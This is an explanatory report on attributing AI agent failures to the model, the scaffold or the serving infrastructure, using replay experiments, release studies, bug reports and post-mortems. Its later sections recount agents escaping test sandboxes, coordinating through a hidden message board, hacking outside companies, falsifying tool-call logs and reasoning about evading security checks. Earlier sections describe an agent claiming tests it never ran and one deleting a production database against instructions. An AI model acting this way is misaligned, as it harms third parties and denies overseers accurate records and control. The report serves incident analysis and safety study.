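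Some evidence never appears in the conversation. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) adds records of how each stage of scoring went, including stages that did not run. Without these records, a clash between the agent's code and a hidden test looks like an ordinary wrong answer. The paper also adds a record of how much of its budget the agent used, because a run that hit its limit can otherwise look like one in which the agent finished and was wrong.

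In the expense example, suppose the fuller trace shows that the context contained only the first page at step 1 but both pages at step 3. The scaffold then caused the error at step 1, while the model approved a wrong amount at step 3 even though the right one was in its context. From the same correct reading of the trace, an investigator looking for the decisive error would blame the scaffold, and one using Chen and colleagues' definition would blame the model.

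The model may still be partly at fault at step 1, even though the page was missing. A more careful model might have noticed that €48 was only a subtotal and asked for the rest of the receipt. A frozen-context test would show whether other models do this.

### Replaying a run with one change

A trace can show that a page was missing, but not that the missing page caused the wrong claim. An investigator can test the cause by replay, which means restoring the agent and its environment to the moment before a chosen step, changing one thing, and letting the agent continue several times. The investigator then compares the failure rates with and without the change.

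The choice of what to change determines what the replay can show. In the expense example, the company might restore the run to just before step 1 and continue it 50 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| What happens at step 1 | Wrong claims in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| The scaffold keeps the recorded output, €48 | 41 |
| The investigator replaces the output with €84 | 2 |
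| The model answers again from the recorded context | 39 |
| The model answers again with both pages in the context | 3 |

The first two rows confirm that the error at step 1 mattered, but they don't show whether the model or the scaffold caused it, because the investigator replaced the output without testing what produced it. The last two rows separate the causes. The model nearly always goes wrong again when given the recorded context, and hardly ever does when the missing page is restored. If the fourth row had also shown about 40 wrong claims, the model would be misreading complete receipts. If the third row had shown only 5, the recorded run would have been a case of the model making an error it rarely makes with that context.

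The first row also shows a weakness in the check at step 3, which let through about four wrong amounts in five even though it had the full receipt.

Researchers have also used replay to test how a scaffold handles context. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Min and colleagues restarted runs at 590 points where the scaffold had just summarised the conversation. From each point, they continued the run three to five times with the new summary and the same number of times with a fuller history. A difference in results between the two sets of runs would come from the summary, since the model and the task stay the same.

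Replay remains uncommon in research on agent failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers in this area. One model identified a single paper that restored a working state mid-run and continued the same agent, and the other identified three.

### What replay needs and where it misleads

Replay needs the complete recorded context at the chosen step and an environment that the investigator can reset. The investigator can reset a test mailbox or a copy of a code repository, but usually not a live website or a customer's bank account.

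Even controlled environments are hard to restore exactly. *Executable Prefix Values* re-executed every recorded command in a fresh copy of the environment and rejected a run as soon as any result differed from the record. It could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs. Measuring the chance of success along the whole length of a failed run took an average of 331 continuations per run. Testing one suspected step, as in the expense example, takes far fewer.

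A restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state all behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. When they saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

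The experiments used a fixed sequence of actions instead of a model, and the final scores never changed, so it is unclear how often this would alter an attribution. They do show that comparing restored copies with each other is not enough. The investigator should also continue a restored run unchanged and compare it with the original. Providers' models often give different outputs for the same input, so comparisons involving them have to use rates over many continuations.

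Correcting a step can make a run succeed even if that step did not cause the original failure. For example, an investigator might replace a wrong search query with one that happens to contain the answer, which gives the agent extra help. The investigator can detect this with two controls, inserting a neutral message at the same step and making a similar correction at a step that nobody suspects.

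Another mistake is to correct the history without correcting the environment. If the agent has already filed a claim for €48 and the investigator changes the amount to €84 only in the record, the model continues from a history that contradicts the claims server. The investigator has to restart from before the filing or change both the record and the server.

A run restarted at step 80 of 100 may also fail because it runs out of steps. *Executable Prefix Values* gave the continuations of ten runs a full new budget, and the step with the largest loss moved by more than three steps in four of the runs.

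If correcting a suspected error doesn't make the run succeed, the result is hard to interpret, because the error may have been harmless or the agent may have failed later for another reason. *DoVer* (2025) edits an agent's plan or messages at a suspected step and then resumes the run. On two sets of general assistant tasks, it turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes and left the others undecided.

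Chen and colleagues change the input at a suspected step, replay the run from there, and check whether the error returns within the next three steps. They don't wait for the final result because later steps introduce unrelated variation. This test can show that a change fixes the local mistake, but not that the mistake caused the whole run to fail.

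## Evidence from software releases and bug reports

A trace records one failed run in detail. Public release histories, bug reports and companies' own explanations of what went wrong cover thousands of failures. These records come from products in everyday use, so they can reveal faults that benchmarks miss, including faults in the servers that run the model. But they are a selective sample, because people report only some failures and companies publish only some of their findings.

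### Thirty-five releases with one model

Scaffolds for coding agents change quickly. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source scaffolds, compared with fewer than one a week for the code editor VS Code. Most of these agents install updates automatically or press users to install them, so an agent's behaviour can change without the user doing anything.

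Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the effect of updates by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that no provider could change it without their knowledge. Each release attempted every task twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt, for a total of 3,500 runs.

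The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 23% to 39%. The success rate showed no significant trend over time ($\rho = 0.208$, $p = 0.231$), where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. But token use rose clearly ($\rho = 0.743$), from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

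Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the rise in token use to an 8% longer opening prompt and 18% more model calls. Each call resends the whole conversation, so each extra call uses many tokens. But if each call adds as much text as before, these two changes would raise token use by only 30% to 40%, whereas the actual rise was about 70%. Longer tool results or a few very long runs may account for the rest.

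Such a change can easily go unnoticed. For example, version 0.1.5, released a day after version 0.1.4, solved the same 26% of tasks but used 52% more tokens (139% more, according to the paper's discussion section). Two of the update's six code changes rewrote the search tools and altered how the scaffold presents tool results to the model. Both passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs correctly but not how many tasks the agent solves or what they cost.

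### What 35 releases and 50 tasks can show

Much of the change in success rate from one release to the next is chance. The two attempts at a task agreed 87.7% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for each release's success rate. With that error, the rates of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual span was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others on these tasks.

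The lack of a significant trend doesn't show that the scaffold failed to improve. With 35 releases, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, which allows for a slight decline or a fairly steady improvement. Qwen Code's developers may also have tuned later releases to newer models, in which case an older model would benefit less from them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues left out version 0.0.11 because a known bug severely restricted its tools. That makes sense for studying a trend, but it removes an obvious example of an update that breaks an agent.

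Ben Sghaier and colleagues also tried to identify which parts of the scaffold caused the changes. They assigned each modified file to one of ten components, then correlated nine measures of change in each component with tasks solved, tokens and tool calls. They singled out two components as risky: the layer that formats requests to the model and interprets its replies, and the one that manages the context. Their conclusion is plausible because both components affect what the model reads, but the evidence is weak.

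In the model-facing layer, a higher ratio of added to deleted lines is linked to fewer solved tasks, but the correlation is barely significant ($\rho = -0.336$, $p = 0.049$) and shrinks to −0.221 after adjusting for the size of each release. Because the measure is a ratio, the result doesn't show that large changes are risky. Over the whole series, a higher ratio in this layer also went with lower token use. For context management, the only significant link is with higher token use.

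Ten components, nine measures and three outcomes give up to 270 correlations. If none were real, about 13 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found five significant correlations using each release's own figures and six using the changes between releases. They say they corrected for multiple tests, but the printed p-values match uncorrected ones, and a standard correction across all 270 would leave none significant.

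Shared trends over time can also produce misleading correlations. Releases that came out when there were more unsorted bug reports used more tokens ($\rho = 0.566$), but a backlog of reports can't make a model write more. Both grew as the project aged, and the correlation between their changes from one release to the next is near zero ($\rho = -0.025$). Only an ablation of the two suspected changes could show what raised token use in version 0.1.5.

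### Bugs that need both a model output and a scaffold response

Bug reports can show how a particular failure happened, which a correlation across releases can't. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied failures that appear only when the model produces a particular kind of output and the scaffold handles it badly. They started with 32,373 reports about two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two libraries for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. After filtering, they read 3,037 reports and classified 255 (8.4%) as "agent-reactive" bugs.

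In 108 of these cases, the agent seemed to work normally but gave a wrong result without warning. It crashed or left the session unusable in 71, showed an error message instead of an answer in 34, repeated itself without progress in 33 and stopped responding in 9. The silent errors can be hard to catch. In one case, Codex claimed to have tested a web page with browser tools the user had never given it, and only the log of tool calls showed that it had not tested the page.

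The next table lists the model behaviours that triggered the bugs, how often the project's developers accepted a change to the scaffold, and how often they said the model needed to improve.

| What the model did | Cases | Scaffold change accepted | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| Called a tool with unexpected values | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| Replied in a format the scaffold couldn't read | 49 | 18 | 5 |
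| Took a valid action that the scaffold couldn't manage | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Made a false claim about what it had done or seen | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Filled up the context | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Used a tool name or argument that doesn't exist | 11 | 5 | 0 |

The same model behaviour has different consequences in different scaffolds. When a model called a tool with unexpected values, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, because it usually passes the underlying software error through. Gemini CLI returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. An investigator who saw only the crash or the loop might not realise that the model had made a similar mistake in both.

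Both the model and the scaffold contributed to one reported failure in Codex. A main agent in Codex can start a sub-agent and give it a copy of the conversation so far. The scaffold adds an instruction for the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task. In the reported case, the sub-agent ignored that instruction, took the main agent's plans as its own instructions and tried to start further sub-agents. A model that followed the scaffold's instruction would have avoided this, and a scaffold that left the main agent's plans out of the copy or didn't let sub-agents start others probably would have too.

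At least one case in the collection is an ordinary scaffold bug that a model happened to expose, not a joint failure in this sense. Gemini CLI once passed a model's description of a code change to the command line without escaping its special characters, so the command line treated part of the description as a command and removed that part. The model's text was valid, and an engineer could reproduce the fault by typing the same text, with no model involved.

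### Whom users and developers blame

Users mostly wanted changes to the scaffold. In 168 of the 255 cases (66%), they had written a code change or complained about the scaffold, sometimes along with the model. They complained about the model alone in only 7 cases. Developers accepted a scaffold change in 62 cases, attributed the problem to the model in 39, took no clear position in 116 and didn't respond in 38.

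Users and developers directly disagreed in only 19 cases (7%), with users pointing to the scaffold and developers to the model. In ten of these, the model ignored instructions. In one, Codex overwrote a user's edits without asking. The user suggested having the scaffold check whether a file had changed before applying the model's edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." The developer may have been right about the best remedy, but the reply doesn't establish what caused the overwriting. Accepting the scaffold change wouldn't have established the cause either.

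These results seem to conflict with Ben Sghaier and colleagues' observation that users typically blame the model when an update makes an agent worse. The difference is probably due partly to where people complain. People who write to a scaffold's developers, sometimes with a code change attached, already think the scaffold can be fixed. Someone who posts on a general forum that an agent has become worse may not know that the scaffold changed.

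Chen and colleagues' selection criteria strengthen this tendency. They kept only reports that had attracted enough attention, which left 27% of those that could involve a model call. For LangChain and CrewAI, a report also needed a linked code change, so someone had already proposed changing the software for every report from those projects. Silent errors are also likely to be underrepresented, because users can't report what they don't notice. So the 8.4% is not an estimate of the share of agent failures that come from the combination of model and scaffold.

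### Serving infrastructure as a third possible cause

A failure can also begin in the serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that run a trained model and choose its output tokens. A fault there can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the model's weights or the scaffold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025 and made Claude's answers worse.

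The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long contexts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

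The second fault was a server setting that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which put Thai characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The third was in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens before the system chooses one of them at random. This step used a fast approximate method that sometimes returned the wrong tokens and could leave out the most probable one. A workaround had hidden this problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

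An outsider could easily have blamed the model or the scaffold for any of these problems. In an early notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4.1 might have trouble calling tools in Claude Code. An engineer who saw a malformed tool call would naturally suspect the model or the code that interprets its output.

An engineer can test whether the servers are at fault by keeping the model and scaffold the same and changing the company that hosts the model. Amazon and Google also offer Claude, and the second and third faults did not affect either service. If an engineer had sent the same frozen context many times through Anthropic and through Amazon, and errors had appeared only through Anthropic, that would have been evidence of a server fault, provided that both services used the same model version and settings. Detecting a rare fault takes many attempts, though. If 0.8%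 of sessions go to the wrong server, the engineer needs about 370 separate sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the request within a session helps much less, because the repeats tend to reach the same server.

### What providers offered as evidence

Anthropic traced the 2026 complaints about Claude Code, by contrast, to three scaffold changes. This table compares the evidence for all six faults.

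| Fault | Part responsible | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers (2025) | Serving infrastructure | Counts of affected requests and a corrected routing rule |
| Unlikely tokens in the output (2025) | Serving infrastructure | A faulty setting whose dates match the symptoms, and its reversal |
| Most probable token lost (2025) | Serving infrastructure | A short program that reproduces the error |
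| Lower reasoning setting (2026) | Scaffold | User complaints after the change, and internal tests showing slightly worse results |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn (2026) | Scaffold | A faulty piece of code that explains the reported forgetfulness |
| Limit on answer length (2026) | Scaffold | An ablation in which one evaluation fell by 3% |

The short program is strong evidence that the third fault existed, because it isolates the faulty operation and gives correct results on a different type of processor. It doesn't show how many bad answers the fault caused. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

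The evidence about answer length is weaker. Anthropic ran a broad set of evaluations for its ablation, and one of them showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Its appearance in both models makes the drop more credible, but with so many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, and Anthropic gave no margin of error.

In both years, Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems at first. In 2025, this was partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and partly because privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In 2026, two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding and confirming it took more than a week. Anthropic says more of its staff will now use the exact version customers have.

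OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large cause. The team believed that several smaller problems had combined with gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as automatic shortening of the conversation.

OpenAI seems to have missed at least one scaffold fault in that investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a release of October 1, 2025, about a month before OpenAI published its findings. A security measure ran before the main program started, so commands launched by the agent received different environment settings from those in the user's own command line. Fitch found that the fault gave no obvious error message and appeared only in public builds on computers with certain settings. He reported it with a reproduction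 on January 8, 2026, and lists a fix dated the next day. It is unclear how many of the original complaints this fault explains, but investigators who find no large cause can easily miss a fault that affects only some users.

### Why post-mortems rarely blame the model

None of the six faults in the table is in the model's trained weights, partly because these investigations begin when users report that a product has become worse. If the provider hasn't changed the weights, something else must have changed. A weakness that a model has had since its release may cause failures every day without prompting a post-mortem. These accounts are therefore good evidence about what made an agent worse, but they can't show how many of its failures come from the model.

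Outsiders also have to trust the provider about the parts they can't inspect. In 2026, Anthropic said it had immediately confirmed that its API and servers were unaffected, but it didn't publish the data behind that statement. Fortune (2026) reported that some users remained sceptical and quoted one who appreciated the post-mortem but doubted that it covered every problem. A provider may also find it less embarrassing to admit a software bug than a deliberate cut in quality, although nothing in these cases shows that Anthropic hid such a cut.

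An integrator can rely less on the provider's account by collecting its own baseline while the product is working well. It could save a few hundred frozen contexts and send them directly to the provider's API every week, and run an old, unchanged version of its scaffold on a fixed set of tasks. If the product gets worse while both results stay the same, the scaffold update is the likely cause. If the answers to the frozen contexts get worse, the change is on the provider's side, though the integrator still can't tell whether the model or the servers changed.

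## What the incident reports of 2025 and 2026 blamed

The post-mortems on Claude Code and Codex explained why a product had become worse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to explain more serious failures, in which agents broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of how well the companies' models could hack. All three companies found faults in the test set-up, but OpenAI put much more of the blame on its models than Anthropic did.

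### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but many found a way to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

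OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and published a technical report in August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares depend partly on how many runs of each model OpenAI started, so they aren't failure rates.

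OpenAI attributed the breach to several causes that rarely occur together. The table lists the main causes and the evidence for each.

| Where the cause lay | What OpenAI blamed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training that had rewarded cheating and probing of infrastructure | Both became more common during training runs behind the main model |
| Benchmark | Tasks that may have no solution | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved |
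| Run settings | Very large reasoning budgets | Agents with more reasoning were more likely to use the message board |
| Scaffold | A light system prompt and no production safeguards | A comparison with a production scaffold and prompt |
| Infrastructure | A shared internal service with unknown vulnerabilities | A reconstruction of the agents' actions |
| Staff | Early alerts that didn't stop the evaluation | A timeline of the alerts and responses |

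Unsolved tasks made up only 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the message board. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that longer runs were riskier, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a task being unsolved from the effect of a longer run. Running the same agents, with the same budgets, on tasks known to be solvable would help separate them.

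### How a fault in the surroundings became a trait of the model

OpenAI searched old training runs for similar behaviour. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden original and was rewarded for it. Other agents were rewarded for probing their environment when the tools they needed were missing or broken. Such rewards make a model more likely to repeat the behaviour.

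An earlier message board and an unintended route to the internet were also available during part of the main model's training. A fault in the training environment can therefore become a tendency of the trained model, and fixing the environment afterwards doesn't remove it. An investigator who examined only the July runs would correctly find the tendency in the model but miss where it came from.

Events in early July fit this explanation. On July 6, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and replaced the compromised service with a clean copy, which erased the old messages. The evaluations restarted on July 7, and within a day agents had set up a new message board by a different method, so they didn't need the old messages to do this. This wasn't a controlled test of the model, though, because the agents still had unsolvable tasks and a shared service.

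OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. On June 27, a security alert led them to agents using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these missed warnings. Stopping the evaluation in June might well have prevented the July breach, but the decision to let it run doesn't explain why the agents behaved as they did.

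### OpenAI's test of a production scaffold

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall below 1% of its original level when OpenAI used a production scaffold and system prompt instead of the light prompts it gives research models. This is the most direct experimental evidence OpenAI's report gives about the scaffold's role.

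If the result holds up, a different scaffold and prompt could have prevented most of the attacks without any change to the model. OpenAI changed both, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of runs or name the model it tested, and "can drop" may describe the best case. Because agents recruited one another, the effect on a large group is hard to predict from the rate for one agent. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, but so few agents might never have found one another.

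OpenAI also applied its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, to some of the recorded runs. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In a live run, however, the agents might have responded to the reviewer by trying something else. METR found that they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

### What METR's investigation adds

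OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' work. A language model classified the motives, and METR had no time to check the results carefully.

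The agents were wrong about how they would be scored. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but had also read the benchmark's paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they got them. According to METR, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Much of their effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into evading a check that didn't exist. An accurate description of the scoring might have prevented the attack, although it would also have made ordinary cheating easier.

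METR's evidence also makes it hard to attribute the agents' conduct to a misunderstanding of the task. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness in the target software, and METR found that they often wrote in their reasoning that they were acting outside the task. One agent acknowledged this and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its stated reasons involve the benchmark and the other agents, but a different model might have taken them as reasons to stop.

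The records were not fully reliable. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified tool calls so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

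METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Its findings therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did and the part impossible tasks played, but they don't independently confirm OpenAI's explanation of how training produced the behaviour.

The agents reached Hugging Face through a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the customer had left the application open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI agrees on both points but adds that its model exploited the application. The open application explains how the agents could get in, but not why they chose to use it.

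### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments.

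The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the text. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In this report's terms, the scaffold gave the model false information about its environment. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but conceded that the distinction isn't sharp.

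That was Anthropic's position in July, and it should not be taken as the company's final view. In September, Anthropic published a further assessment that covers a fourth incident, from a test by the same partner with the same kind of misconfiguration. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* presents the September assessment as a correction of the July diagnosis and counts seven runs by four models in all.

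Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a security test and broken into another company. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed that company's internal systems. According to CTV News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Cyber Daily that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

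Meta attributed the misconfiguration to its contractor, Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding on both sides and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive asking about Meta's own containment, monitoring and procedures for approving tests with reduced safeguards. Meta's controls could have been weak even if Irregular made the original error.

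### Whether the misconfiguration explains the models' conduct

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems. Without an internet connection, the same behaviour would have stayed inside the exercise. Models from two developers broke into real systems under the same fault, which also points to the test set-up, much as a failure that persists after a model swap does.

The false prompt explains part of the conduct as well. A model that has been told to attack a simulated network, and that has no reason to doubt it, is doing its task when it attacks a realistic target. It explains less once the model has evidence that the target is real. From that point, Anthropic's three models behaved differently:

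| Model | Runs | Conduct once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real and continued in every run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems then ran. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later treated the 2026 date on the machines as proof that the environment was staged. Even in July, Anthropic assigned part of the problem to the model. The company says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings, and that it will train more on this.

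The internal model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic notes that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Only one of the six runs ended with the model stopping. If all six had been equally likely to end that way, there would have been a one-in-six chance that the run that did was the newest model's. Each model also faced a different scenario, and the evidence that the target was real may have been clearer in some than in others.

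Anthropic was looking for runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access, so a model that noticed the internet connection and stopped before breaking in would not have counted as an incident. These six runs also can't show, then, how often each model behaves well in that situation.

Anthropic suggests that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A developer could test this safely in a sealed copy of the environment with simulated outside companies, running each model with the original prompt, with one that correctly describes internet access, and with one that explicitly limits the targets. If every model stayed within the limits, the original prompt would explain most of the conduct. If Opus 4.7 still attacked systems it had identified as out of bounds, better prompting would not be enough.

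### Changes to models and changes to surroundings

OpenAI changed both the models and the scaffold around them. It stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives on July 25. For future models, it plans more training on safe behaviour, rewards that discourage cheating, and thresholds for intervening when a training run goes wrong. Around the models, it is restricting network access, isolating risky code more strictly, monitoring the models' reasoning and giving staff clearer rules for stopping an evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

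Apart from the extra training prompted by Mythos 5, the changes Anthropic announced in July concerned the models' surroundings. They included continuous monitoring of evaluations, better tools for investigating them and closer checks on contractors. These changes follow from Anthropic's diagnosis, but they would also make sense if the models were more at fault than it thought, because a sealed environment limits the harm any model can do.

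Replit, which makes a coding agent, had made a similar choice a year earlier. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted a production database after he told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the product would keep development and production databases separate. This separation protects the data whichever model the agent uses, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the instruction.

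Several changes usually follow an incident at once, so if no more incidents occur, investigators can't tell which change worked. They could learn more from frozen-context tests, which run models from a fixed point in a saved transcript. OpenAI has transcripts of more than a thousand runs, many of which include the moment when an agent discovered the message board. Investigators could test several models from that moment, first with the original system prompt and then with a production one, or with a note that the task may be impossible and that the agent may say so.

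Locking away OpenAI's main model was a reasonable precaution, but it also keeps investigators from including it in such a test. A full inquiry would also need access to the training history. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address the root causes, which could take weeks or months. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. In July, Anthropic said the access under discussion included querying the relevant models, which would let METR run the tests it couldn't run on OpenAI's main model.

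## When the question has no single answer

Two investigators can agree on every fact about a failure and still disagree about whether to blame the model or the scaffold. The question rests on four assumptions, each of which can be false: that one cause rules out the other, that a model has a failure rate independent of the scaffold, that people agree on how well each part should perform, and that a fixed line separates the model from the scaffold.

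### When either change would have been enough

In the email example, the assistant forwarded the invoice in 12% of runs. Using a different model lowered that to 4%, and adding a confirmation step lowered it to zero. If each failed run would have had a definite outcome under each change, then in at least two thirds of the failures, either change alone would have prevented the leak. In those runs, the model and the scaffold each caused the leak.

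Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more elaborate definition in *Causes and Explanations*, which now has three versions. Halpern (2015) proves in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three. The model's obedience and the missing confirmation step both pass, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

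Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, make causation a matter of degree. If $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depends on a given factor, then that factor's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A factor's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any single vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The leak already depends on both the model and the missing confirmation step, so $k$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1. These degrees add up to 2, so they can't serve as shares of the blame.

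### When neither change would have been enough

Now suppose the scaffold also has a fixed rule that sends any invoice a correspondent asks for. The stranger receives two copies, one from the model and one from the rule. An engineer who replaced only the model, then restored it and deleted only the rule, would see one copy leak each time and might conclude that neither was at fault.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition avoids this by testing each factor in a hypothetical case where the other is different. The leak depends on the model's reply if the rule is removed, and on the rule if the reply is removed, so each is a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the investigator can hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The two factors are then a cause together, and each alone is only "part of a cause". Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing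 way to argue that one definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

Timing complicates the question further. Suppose the rule runs at midnight and skips requests that already have an answer. The model sends the invoice at nine in the morning, so the rule does nothing. Under the but-for test, the model isn't a cause, because the invoice would have leaked that night anyway. Philosophers discuss a case with the same structure, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw. By the same reasoning, the model caused the leak and the rule did not. This correctly describes what happened, but it's a poor guide to repair, because if the company replaced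 only the model, the rule would still leak the next invoice at midnight.

The verdict also depends on which facts the investigator includes. If the analysis leaves out which of the two sent the invoice, the model and the rule look alike, and the original definition makes both causes. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), there is not necessarily a "right" causal model to settle such choices. The definitions also assume that background conditions fully determine the outcome. An investigator usually can't recreate a model's random draws, so in practice the definitions usually give limits such as "at least two thirds" rather than a verdict on one run.

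### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A model can't act without some scaffold, so it has no failure rate until someone chooses a scaffold. A September 2026 result on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much can depend on that choice. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. It earns credit for completing levels and loses some of that credit when it needs more actions than people did.

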